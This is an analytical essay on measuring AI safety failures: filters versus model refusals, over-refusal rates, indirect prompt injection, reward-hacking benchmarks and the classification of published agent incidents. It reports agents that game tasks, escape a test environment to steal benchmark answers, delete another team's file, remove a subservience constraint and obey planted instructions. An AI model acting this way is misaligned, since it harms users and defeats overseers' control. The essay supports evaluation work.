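Using layers of different designs may not solve this. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) measured the overlap between pairs of safeguards. The highest correlation, 0.646, was between two probes that read the same network at different depths, but it was only 0.026 above the paper's null value, so the shared design explains little of it. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) notes that researchers have found correlated errors among language models from different vendors. It also cites Knight and Leveson's older software engineering work, which showed that separately written versions of a program did not fail independently.

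Testers can directly measure how much the layers' weaknesses overlap by running the same prompts past every layer. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* distinguishes this from attacking each safeguard separately and checking whether both fail on the same topic. Two filters may both be vulnerable on malware, for example, but to different wordings, and an attacker who faces both needs one wording that gets past both. The paper therefore scores each safeguard on the final prompts produced by attacks on every other safeguard.

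### When a study counts a block as a refusal

Outside researchers usually can't switch off a provider's filters, and many record a filter's block and a model's refusal as the same thing. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models in May 2026. Each set of three prompts posed a similar task for different proteins: a harmless human one, one from a dangerous pathogen, and a "dual-use" one, such as a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. The study counted a strict refusal when the model or the service declined or deflected the task. The rate of strict refusals ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

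The company providing the model explained more of this spread than its country did. Four Claude models accessed through Anthropic's service refused 43.8% of the harmless prompts, while other companies' models refused 12.9%. Weidener and colleagues sensibly attribute this to the access path, meaning the model plus any filters the company puts around it, and not to the model's weights.

One finding the study stresses, that 99.8% of the refusals through Anthropic's path carry the same reason code, "safety policy", is weaker evidence than it looks. The study assigned that code automatically whenever a provider's content filter blocked an answer, without consulting the judges, so the uniformity may partly reflect this rule. A separate test of 15 plainly dangerous prompts is more informative. All four Claude models scored 100%, and every refusal was a filter block. The score shows that Anthropic's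 service stopped the requests, but not whether Claude would have refused them.

The same doubt applies to the paper's comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Refusals of harmless prompts rose from 33.3% to 76.6% between the two versions, while refusals of dual-use prompts stayed at 100%. Weidener and colleagues call this a regression and suggest that training on human feedback can make a model overcautious, but a stricter filter would produce the same figures. Anthropic could settle the question by rerunning the prompts without filters.

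*RefusalBench* credits a provider's block as a refusal. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from a firm called Superagent, does the opposite. It drops any prompt that the provider blocked before the model saw it, and reports those prompts separately. The choice hardly mattered there, because it affected only three prompts, all sent to Kimi. In the staged example it matters a great deal:

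| Share of harmful requests handled safely | Original input filter | Better input filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks count as refusals | 98% | 99% |
| Requests blocked at the input are left out | 85% | 70% |
| Requests blocked at the input are rerun without the filter | 92.8% | 92.8% |

Counting blocks as refusals makes the system look slightly better after the change, which is accurate for the system but misleading about the model. Excluding blocked requests makes the model look much worse, because the filter has removed the easy ones. Only the rerun shows that the model has not changed. If a rerun is impossible, a study should report the number of blocks beside the score, as Ubicloud does, so readers can calculate the result either way.

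Excluding blocked requests from a score doesn't remove every effect of a provider's filters. In the Ubicloud study, Claude Opus 4.8 resisted an adaptive AI attacker far better than the three open models did, and Superagent suggests that the safety systems around Claude are the most likely reason. It presents this as an interpretation because it measured the gap but not the cause. If so, filters that act on the output or steer the model still contributed to a score meant to exclude the provider's input blocks.

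The newest large comparison, the Safety Index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched in December 2026, has a similar problem. The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives refusals more weight (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' own services and runs open models locally, without safety classifiers. It says this simulates what a motivated attacker could do, and the method is fair for that purpose, because an attacker can download an open model and run it without filters. But a closed model's lead on the index could come entirely from its maker's filters, so the ranking doesn't show which company better trained its model to refuse.

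Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the API, the interface developers use to access a model, from refusals by the model itself. This helps a customer who plans to run an open model behind a filter and wants a like-for-like comparison with a closed model. But it is still unknown how the closed model would have answered the requests that the API stopped.

### Testing before and after safeguards

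Companies can close that gap, because they can test their own models without filters. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that companies should publish results from both before and after they add safeguards. A "pre-mitigation" model refuses nothing, so testing it shows what an attacker could get by stealing the weights or defeating every protection. A "post-mitigation" model has safety training, filters or both.

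A model may fail to help with a weapon because it refuses or because it doesn't know how, and the company developing it should make different decisions in each case. If the model has dangerous knowledge but refuses reliably, the company may be able to offer the model through an API, but should not release the weights. If the model has no dangerous knowledge and does not refuse reliably, it may be safe to release, but the company will need better safeguards for a more capable successor.

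*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary by the same team, illustrates this with four models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70 to 75% on a test of chemistry knowledge that could be misused. GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests based on that test, and o1 with fewer than 15%. The team had no versions of the models from before safeguards were added, so the chemistry score is only a stand-in for what those versions could do.

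According to the paper, few companies reported both kinds of result, and their terms were vague. Meta described some tests of Llama 3.1 as "without guardrails", though the model still refused requests during those tests. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" model without stating how often it refused.

Two sets of results are not enough to assign fault. Bowen and colleagues count both a model's trained refusals and a separate classifier's blocks as refusals, so o1's low rate could come from either. A company would need to run the same prompts in three configurations: a "helpful-only" model trained not to refuse, the released model without filters, and the finished product. The difference between the first and second shows the effect of safety training, and the difference between the second and third shows what the filters add.

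Testing only the finished product is still useful for estimating how much an attacker has to spend. In July 2026, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. The developers of the latter two would still need results for each layer to know what to fix first.

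### Harmless requests that a filter blocks

A filter makes an error when it blocks a harmless request, and so does a model when it refuses one. Neither error stops an attack, but using the total number of blocks to measure success counts the filter's errors as successes.

Suppose the original input filter in the hypothetical month wrongly blocks 0.5% of the 990,000 harmless requests, or 4,950. A dashboard that adds these to the 6,000 blocked harmful requests would show 10,950 blocks. Now suppose the better filter catches more harmful requests, partly because the company lowered its threshold, and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones. The dashboard would show 28,800 blocks, of which 19,800 are harmless requests. The company has prevented 100 delivered failures by blocking another 14,850 harmless requests. Some companies would accept that trade for questions about biological weapons and few would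 for insults, but nobody can weigh it if the dashboard counts harmless blocks as attacks stopped.

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* shows how to divide these errors between filter and model, using XSTest, a public set that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. Jev, the input filter, blocked 24 of the harmless questions, and the model refused another three. When the model ran without the filter, the study recorded only three refusals on the same set, so the model must have answered at least 21 of the 24 questions that Jev blocked. The filter therefore caused nearly all the wrongful blocks. A keyword detector had also misclassified one of the three recorded refusals, in which the model had actually answered a question about pineapples joining political parties.

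When the output filter blocks the answer to a harmless request, someone has to read the answer to decide whether the model or the filter was at fault. For example, when the filter blocks a bedtime story that a parent asked for, the model is at fault if the story contains a graphic torture scene, and the filter is at fault if the story is harmless.

### Cause and blame

If rerunning the system with a working filter or a better model prevents a delivered failure, then the weakness of the original layer was one of its causes. All 200 delivered failures in the original system got past the input filter, the model and the output filter, so fixing any one of the three would have prevented them. Dividing the 200 among the layers would therefore be arbitrary. It is more accurate to report that every layer missed all 200, and then to ask which layer would be easiest to improve.

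To assign fault, an analyst has to decide who should have acted differently, which requires the policy and some knowledge of what each party knew. Suppose a user tells a model that she manages a Wi-Fi network and has permission to test its password. The model explains how, and the network turns out to be her neighbour's. If the model refuses the same request without the claim, her lie was a cause of the answer, and she is to blame for lying. The model also failed if the policy requires some proof of such claims. If the policy lets the model accept them without proof, the answer was not a harmful completion, even though it helped her do harm.

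Researchers can vary claims about a user's credentials to see how much they matter. Weidener and colleagues reran 36 of their prompts on five models with four system prompts, one of which vouched for the user as a credentialed biomedical researcher. The two Claude models still refused all the pathogen and dual-use prompts, so the credential would not have helped either a liar or an honest researcher get answers to them.

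Some answers could help an attacker but are allowed because they have legitimate uses. The dual-use prompts in *RefusalBench* have a plausible research purpose, while its 15 plainly dangerous prompts have none. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use prompts and 96% of the dangerous ones. Someone who thinks a model should refuse all dual-use work will see the 17% as a serious weakness, but a provider whose policy permits such research could see both figures as evidence that the policy is working. If a permitted answer later contributes to harm, the provider should record that as a downside of the policy, not as a model failure.

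The policy may also be wrong. If it fails to forbid something dangerous, a model that follows it perfectly will produce dangerous answers and have a failure rate of zero. The people who wrote the policy are responsible, and more safety training under the same rules would not help. After they correct it, the analyst can judge the old answers again under the new version, but should publish the two rates separately. Otherwise the model will seem to have got worse when only the policy changed.

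Finally, an operator, meaning a business that builds its product on the provider's model, may have disabled a filter. In the original system, switching off the output filter would raise delivered failures from 200 to 600 while the model's failure rate stayed at 15%, so the operator's decision would have caused the additional 400. The operator deserves most of the blame if the provider had warned against it, and less if the provider shipped the filter switched off, as Google does with the adjustable filters on its recent Gemini models. To tell these cases apart, the log has to record each setting and who chose it. It must also record who wrote the harmful instruction, since a user who asks a system to summarise a web page is not to blame for a command that someone else hid in the page.

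## Agents: planted instructions and harm nobody asked for

A list of only the user, the model and the filter omits the people who write what the model reads while it works. An *agent* is a model that uses tools, for example to open web pages, read email or change files, and much of what it reads comes from strangers. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone plants an instruction in that material so that the agent will follow it as if it came from the user. The attacker never sends the provider a request, and the user is the victim.

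*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check for urgent emails. One message, which looks like marketing, contains an instruction to mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the agent obeys, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

With only two labels, this counts as an unprompted failure, like the bedtime story with the torture scene, because the request is harmless and the action is harmful. But the company would fix the story by training the model on what suits a child, and would fix the email case by training the agent not to follow instructions in what it reads. A provider that treats the model's whole input as "the request" makes a worse mistake, because it will log a harmful request from this user's account, and automatic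 enforcement may then suspend the victim.

Sometimes there is no request to label. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent received a harmless request to free up space in a build cache, a store of files that several teams of programmers share. Everything the agent read was also harmless, but it deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

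### Three classes and their denominators

These cases need three classes, each with its own denominator:

| Class | Who wanted the harm | Divide failures by | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked by the user | The user | Harmful requests | An agent breaks into a neighbour's Wi-Fi because the user told it to. |
| Attacked through content | Whoever planted the instruction | Exposures to planted instructions | An agent hides an email because another email told it to. |
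| Not attacked | Nobody | Ordinary task runs | An agent deletes another team's file to free up space. |

The top row also includes harmful requests from people who don't know the policy, because a log can seldom tell them from deliberate attackers.

An *exposure* is a run in which the agent reads a planted instruction, whether or not it obeys. A web page containing such an instruction causes 500 exposures if 500 agents read it, and none if no agent does. The number of these pages reflects how active attackers are, so exposures are a better measure of how often agents had a chance to fail.

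Exposures to planted instructions are much harder to count than harmful requests. A company that looks for planted instructions only after something has gone wrong will find mostly the ones that worked, so its measured failure rate will be near 100%. It should also search the material that agents read in a random sample of all runs. When it finds both a planted instruction and a harmful action in a run, it can rerun the task without the instruction to check whether the instruction was a cause.

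Suppose an agent service handles 1,000,000 runs in a month. Users send 10,000 harmful requests, and 200 of them lead to a delivered failure (2%). Another 2,000 runs expose the agent to a planted instruction, and 60 of those fail (3%). The other 988,000 runs are ordinary, and 988 of them fail (0.1%). Ordinary runs have the lowest failure rate but produce almost four-fifths of the failures.

If the company overlooks the planted instruction in 30 of the 60 failures and files those runs as ordinary, the failure rate for attacks through content drops from 3% to 1.5%, which looks like a large improvement. The rate for ordinary runs stays at about 0.1%, so nobody could tell from it that the 30 cases had moved.

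### Two kinds of percentage on one tracker

On 1 December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched a website where people can compare models on all three classes. It launched with 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the launch announcement, *Gray Swan Launches Frontier Hazard Tracker to Advance Independent AI Safety Measurement*, which IT Business Net carried in 2026, the company pays for these public evaluations itself and has a conflict-of-interest policy. It needs this policy because it also evaluates models privately for AI labs.

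Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts different kinds of percentage side by side in each model's report. These are three of the newest:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The two misuse columns give the chance that a user who attacks the model to get help with a chemical or biological weapon breaks its safeguards within one attempt. *Reward hacking* means getting a good result by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task, such as tampering with the program that scores the work. The reward hacking column gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated on ordinary tasks with no attacker involved, averaged over 25 scenarios.

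GPT-6.2 Astra's 1.4% and 0.8% cannot be meaningfully added or averaged, because one is a share of attack attempts and the other a share of task runs.

The larger percentage also doesn't necessarily indicate the larger problem. If a service received 1,000 such attack attempts and 1,000,000 ordinary tasks, and the test rates held there, it would have 14 breaks and 8,000 cases of cheating. With the volumes reversed, it would have 14,000 breaks and 8 cases of cheating. Even those counts don't settle which matters more, since one useful answer about a nerve agent could do more harm than thousands of skipped software tests. The percentages also change for different reasons, since more skilful attackers would raise only the misuse figures, and tasks with more tempting shortcuts would raise only the reward hacking figures.

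Models can be compared within one column, but small gaps between them may be chance. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% around Claude Opus 5.5's reward-hacking rate of 4.1%. The average can also hide where the cheating happens. Gemini 4 Neon would score 8.0% whether it cheated on every run of two scenarios and never in the other 23, or on 8% of the runs in all 25. The difference would matter to a customer whose work resembles one of those two scenarios.

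Rates from different reward-hacking tests vary widely. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to cheat, such as skipping a verification step, and found rates from 0% to 13.9%. On Gray Swan's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 62.8%. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, an institute that campaigns on AI risk, cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its runs on one early set of tasks. METR's figure includes any tries at cheating that failed. Much of the variation probably comes from the tasks, because researchers who study cheating choose tasks that make it possible. The rate in live use is likely to be lower, because many ordinary runs offer no shortcut worth taking.

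Anyone creating a single safety ranking would have to decide how much each class counts. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest on the tracker's test of indirect prompt injection but cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Someone whose agent reads strangers' email might reasonably choose differently from someone whose agent works unsupervised on the company's own code.

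### Counts from a prompt-injection competition

The best public counts for attacks through content come from a three-week competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Gray Swan ran it with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. The 464 participants tried to hijack agents built on 13 models in 41 scenarios, covering office-style tools, coding and control of a computer screen. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced both. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so a company's reputation could not influence their choice of target.

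| What the competition counted | Number | Successes as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts (one try at hijacking an agent) | 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Submissions (attempts sent in for judging) | 67,634 | 12.8% |
| Successful attacks | 8,648 | |

The organisers placed each participant's text where the agent would read it, so every attempt was an exposure and the right success rate is the 3.2% measured over all attempts. The 12.8% measured over submitted attempts is higher because participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. Nobody judged the unsubmitted attempts, so the 3.2% may leave out some successes.

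The definition of success also leaves out some harm. In 32 of the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its reply did not reveal this. If the agent marked the deadline email as read and then told the user, the attack counted as a failure, even though the action had taken effect. The agents therefore acted on planted instructions at least as often as attacks succeeded, and probably more often.

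Participants, however, could read the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that real attackers rarely have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, not an estimate of how often such attacks happen in practice.

The same competition can produce very different figures. The summary of a talk by Gray Swan's co-founder, Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gives an earlier contest an attack success rate of 100% and also one policy violation in every 25 chats, or 4%. Both can be true if the 100% means that every agent was breached at least once over many tries. The meaning of "attempt" also varies. One panel on Gray Swan's tracker shows 157,308 breaks in 5.7 million attempts, or 2.8%, but it counts each user message as an attempt, so this rate is not comparable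 to the competition's 3.2%, even though the two look close.

AI companies may also report the share of attacks a model resisted instead of the share that succeeded. Cross reports that in October 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness of 99.99% against direct injection, which the user types, and 97.13% against indirect injection, which comes through content. The failure rates are 0.01% and 2.87%, so the model failed about 287 times as often against indirect injection. Averaging the two scores in a system card would give about 98.6% and hide the weakness that matters most for an agent. It would also mix two classes, since the direct tests stand in for attacks by the user.

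### Classifying OpenAI's incidents

In live use, an investigator has to work out which class a case belongs to. Outsiders can practise on cases that OpenAI has published. On 16 September 2026 it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of worrying behaviour from the previous six months, and more reports followed in October.

The best-known case happened earlier, in July, when OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit real security flaws. The models escaped from their closed test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the benchmark's solutions. OpenAI's testers had asked for attacks, but only on the benchmark's targets. *Your AIs don't do what you want* treats the break-in as an extreme case of reward hacking,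 and nobody asked for it, so "not attacked" is the best fit.

The case should be counted against runs of that evaluation under the same conditions, not against ordinary task runs, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' refusals of hacking requests and switched off the classifiers it uses in its products. *V and V takes on OpenAI's long horizon incidents* argues that both alignment and containment failed, disagreeing with a commentator who mainly blames the model. By the test used earlier for filters, both views have some merit, because either a better-behaved model or a stronger test environment would have prevented the break-in.

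The "wiki incident" is harder to classify. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. If the agents began posting of their own accord, the early runs count as not attacked. But agents also read wikis, and any agent that followed an instruction in another agent's post was exposed to a planted instruction, even though no outsider had planted it. The posts alone can't show how many runs involved such exposure. An investigator would need to know what each agent had read before it acted, and should record these cases as exposures to an instruction written by an agent.

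The wiki incident can be counted as one incident, 17,000 posts or an unknown number of runs. To calculate a rate per run, only the number of runs involved can be divided by the total number of runs.

One of the six September reports concerns an agent that removed what a *Fortune* headline called an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). OpenAI's label, misalignment, suggests the class "not attacked". That class is correct only if nobody told the agent to do it and nothing it read suggested it. The same action would be an attack by the user if the user asked for it to get round a restriction, and an attack through content if the idea came from a web page. Because the action looks the same in all three cases, a description of it isn't enough to classify the incident.

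Delay makes it harder to tell whether an agent was following a planted instruction. The four incidents that OpenAI disclosed in October involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose those two until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). By then, a web page that an agent had visited may have changed or disappeared. Unless the company saved a copy of what the agent read, investigators may be unable to rule out a planted instruction, and they should then record the case as "undecided". A report should show these cases separately, because counting them all as "not attacked" would exaggerate how often agents misbehave without being attacked.

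Automatic monitoring doesn't classify incidents either. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. It does not establish that the user broke a policy or that the agent disobeyed. A chart that reports the number of flags as "misaligned actions" therefore also combines user attacks, planted instructions, spontaneous failures and false alarms in a single count.

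Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, reports on a UK evaluation in which agents running on both companies' models took unauthorised actions online. The published incidents can't be used to calculate a rate for any class, because the number of runs behind them is missing. They can't be used to rank companies either, because a company that publishes none of its incidents may have just as many as one that does.

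## Comparing one month with the next

A company that knows both its failures and the number of requests behind them can check whether its system is getting safer. Delivered failures can follow harmful requests or harmless ones, so in any month:

**delivered failures = (harmful requests × their failure rate) + (harmless requests × their failure rate)**

For the hypothetical month of 1,000,000 conversations, this gives 10,000 × 2% plus 990,000 × 1 in 99,000, or 200 + 10 = 210. Both rates are end-to-end. The equation is true by definition and can't explain why anything changed, but any change in the total has to come from at least one of the four numbers on the right:

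| What happens | Harmful requests | Their failure rate | Harmless requests | Their failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More people try the same attacks | up | same | same | same |
| The same attackers find better disguises | same | up | same | same |
| The service gains ordinary customers | same | same | up | same |
| A new model complies more often with harmful requests | same | up | same | same |
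| A new model puts more gore into bedtime stories | same | same | same | up |
| The output filter breaks | same | up | same | up |

The failure rate on harmful requests can rise because the model became more compliant or because attackers disguised their requests better, so a higher rate doesn't by itself show that the model got worse.

### Three months

Two more months of the running example, with unprompted failures held at 10, look like this:

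| | Month one | Month two | Month three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 10,000 | 8,000 | 30,000 |
| Failure rate on harmful requests | 2% | 4% | 1% |
| Failures on harmful requests | 200 | 320 | 300 |
| Unprompted failures | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Delivered failures** | **210** | **330** | **310** |
| **Combined count** | **10,210** | **8,330** | **30,310** |

In month two, the combined count falls by 18% while delivered failures rise by 57%. In month three, the combined count rises by 264% while delivered failures fall by 6%. Harmful requests make up at least 96% of the combined count every month, so changes in the number of failures barely affect it.

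Delivered failures are a better guide, but they can't be used alone to judge the system either. Month three had 48% more of them than month one, although the system was half as likely to fail on each harmful request. More harmful material reached users, and the company has to deal with that. But retraining the model may not be the best response, because the increase came mainly from a surge in requests.

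### Splitting a change between volume and rate

Demographers have long had this problem with death rates, which can rise because people are less healthy or because the population is older. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published a method for splitting such a difference into parts. Das Gupta (1993), in *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for the US Census Bureau, gives a version for any figure that is the product of two factors. Failures on harmful requests are such a figure, and they rose by 120 between months one and two. The split takes five steps:

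1. Average the harmful requests in the two months: (10,000 + 8,000) ÷ 2 = 9,000.
2. Multiply by the change in the failure rate, which is +2 percentage points. The *rate effect* is +180.
3. Average the two failure rates: (2% + 4%) ÷ 2 = 3%.
4. Multiply by the change in harmful requests, which is −2,000. The *volume effect* is −60.
5. Add the two effects: 180 − 60 = 120.

The higher failure rate added 180 failures, and the drop in requests hid a third of them.

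The averages are needed because the effects don't add up to the actual change when a single month is the baseline. With month one as the baseline, the effects are +200 and −40, and their sum is 40 too high. With month two, they are +160 and −80, and their sum is 40 too low. Das Gupta shows the same problem in the fall of the US birth rate between 1940 and 1988, where using 1940 as the standard leaves a small remainder that belongs to neither effect. Kitagawa averaged because rates and composition both change during the period and usually affect each other, so neither end is a natural standard.

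Between months two and three the rate effect is −570 and the volume effect is +550, for a total of −20. A manager who saw only the total would miss both changes. When both factors change this much, the split depends heavily on the averaging. The rate effect would be −240 with month two as the baseline and −900 with month three. All three figures show an improvement, but "570 failures prevented" is too precise a claim for a report.

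The monthly effects also don't sum to the effect over a longer period. Adding the two monthly rate effects gives −390, while comparing month one directly with month three gives −200. Das Gupta devotes a chapter to making comparisons of three or more populations consistent. For most safety reports, it is enough to compare one pair of months and name them.

Das Gupta also warns that these effects are not necessarily causes. The +180 shows that the failure rate rose, but a worse model, a broken filter or more skilful attackers could have caused the rise.

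### A rate that rises while the model improves

Attackers can raise the failure rate without inventing anything new, if more of them use the methods that already work best. Take a different service whose harmful requests are either easy to handle, such as plain questions, or hard, such as well-disguised ones:

| | Share before | Failure rate before | Share after | Failure rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
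| Easy requests | 90% | 1% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Hard requests | 10% | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| **All harmful requests** | | **1.9%** | | **4.9%** |

The system got better at both kinds of request, yet its overall failure rate more than doubled. The company would have drawn the wrong conclusion from that rate, even though it had separated requests from answers and divided by the right number. The better input filter described earlier raised the model failure rate in the same way.

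Kitagawa's method also works for comparing one month with the next. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives the form for groups, in which each group's average failure rate is multiplied by the change in its share, and its average share by the change in its failure rate.

| In percentage points | Effect of the mix | Effect of the failure rates |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests | 0.9% × −40 = −0.36 | 70% × −0.2 = −0.14 |
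| Hard requests | 9.5% × +40 = +3.80 | 30% × −1 = −0.30 |
| **Total** | **+3.44** | **−0.44** |

The two totals add up to the actual rise of 3 points. As Oaxaca and Sierminska point out, the calculation needs only the shares and rates, so a company could publish enough for outsiders to check it without releasing any conversations.

For a monthly chart, it is simpler to keep the weights fixed, which demographers call *direct standardisation*. Applying the new failure rates to the old mix gives 90% × 0.8% + 10% × 9% = 1.62%, down from 1.9%. The chart should still show the 4.9%, because that is the failure rate on the requests people actually sent.

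When one group improves and another gets worse, the choice of fixed weights can determine whether the system appears to have improved overall. If the failure rate had fallen to 0.5% on easy requests and risen to 12% on hard ones, the system would look better on the old mix (1.65% against 1.9%) and worse on the new one (6.25% against 5.5%). A kind of attack that didn't exist in the base month has a weight of zero, so a system could fail on it every time without affecting the standardised rate. Fixed weights also don't correct for changes within a group, such as more elaborate disguises in "hard" requests. The labeller has to sort requests into easy and hard without looking at the current model's answers, because if "hard" means that the model failed, its failure rate on hard requests will always be 100%.

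### Replaying stored requests

Sending the same stored requests to the old and new models, with the same settings and judge, removes the problem of a changing mix and makes the comparison more sensitive. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI marks the changes from the previous model that pass an exact paired McNemar test, which uses only the requests on which the two models' results differed.

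In a hypothetical test, an old model and a new one answer the same 1,000 stored requests. Both models fail on 40 of them, only the new model fails on another 30, and only the old model fails on another 12. The failure rate is 5.2% for the old model and 7% for the new one. If the models were equally good, each of the 42 disagreements would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12 would happen less than 1% of the time. If each model had instead been tested on a different 1,000 requests, with the same two failure rates, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time.

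Stored attacks become outdated, however, and they usually make the new model look better than it is, because companies tend to collect them from the old model's failures. Suppose two equally good models each fail on 500 of 10,000 requests, with only 200 of those requests in common. If the company stores the old model's 500 failures and replays them, the old model will fail on all 500 and the new one on 200, so the new model will appear to fail 60% less often even though the two are equally good.

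OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, or attacks meant to get past a model's refusal training, is biased against earlier GPT models. Attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat those models, and OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that it therefore expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to score lower. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had kept out of training. This addresses memorised attacks, but the prompts were still written to defeat earlier models. A fairer comparison would also include new attacks developed against Astra with the same effort.

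A stored set can also become too easy. OpenAI dropped two older prompt-injection tests from the same card because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be useful in comparing them. Such a set is still worth running to check that old weaknesses have not come back, but a perfect score is weak evidence that a model will resist the attacks people try next month.

### Replaying ordinary conversations before release

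Stored attacks don't show how often a failure will happen in everyday use. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI forecasts this:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
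3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
4. Use an automated grader to label the replies, and treat the share it flags in each category as the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on live conversations and compare.

The method was tested on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The sample excluded enterprise customers, developers' traffic and conversations with file attachments, so the rates may not hold for those.

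The study also shows how badly a stored set of hard prompts can predict live rates. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" are real requests that earlier models handled badly. In three cases where the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the score on these prompts moved in the opposite direction:

| New model | Category | Live failures per 100,000 replies | Unsafe answers to hard prompts | Replay, per 100,000 replies |
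|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% | 26.2 → 15.9 |

The replay predicted the direction correctly for 12 of the 13 changes that large, and the hard prompts did so for 7. Extremism accounts for part of the gap. None of the models gave an unsafe answer to the hard prompts in that category, so the prompts predicted no change three times, and Williams and colleagues counted each as a miss. Without extremism, the replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10, a much smaller advantage on very few cases.

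The forecasts of the actual rates were less impressive. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the work, reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a true rate of 10 might be forecast as 15 or 6.7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the live rate was 35.2. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The replay was closer than that assumption in 11 of all 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay is therefore more useful for warning of large changes than for measuring small ones.

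These live rates are shares of all replies, so they rise when harmful requests become more common, even if the model stays the same. A replay of old conversations can't capture that change. To see how much this mattered, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release as well as on GPT-5.2's. The change in conversations mattered less than differences between the test setup and the live service, which caused most of the largest errors. If the setup had matched the live service perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. That is reassuring for releases a few months apart, but a major new feature could change people's requests much more.

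In the median category, rates also varied more while a single model was in service than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was updating system prompts during those weeks. A company that compares the month before a release with the month after could easily mistake ordinary drift for an effect of the new model. It should first check how much the rate moved in earlier months when the model stayed the same.

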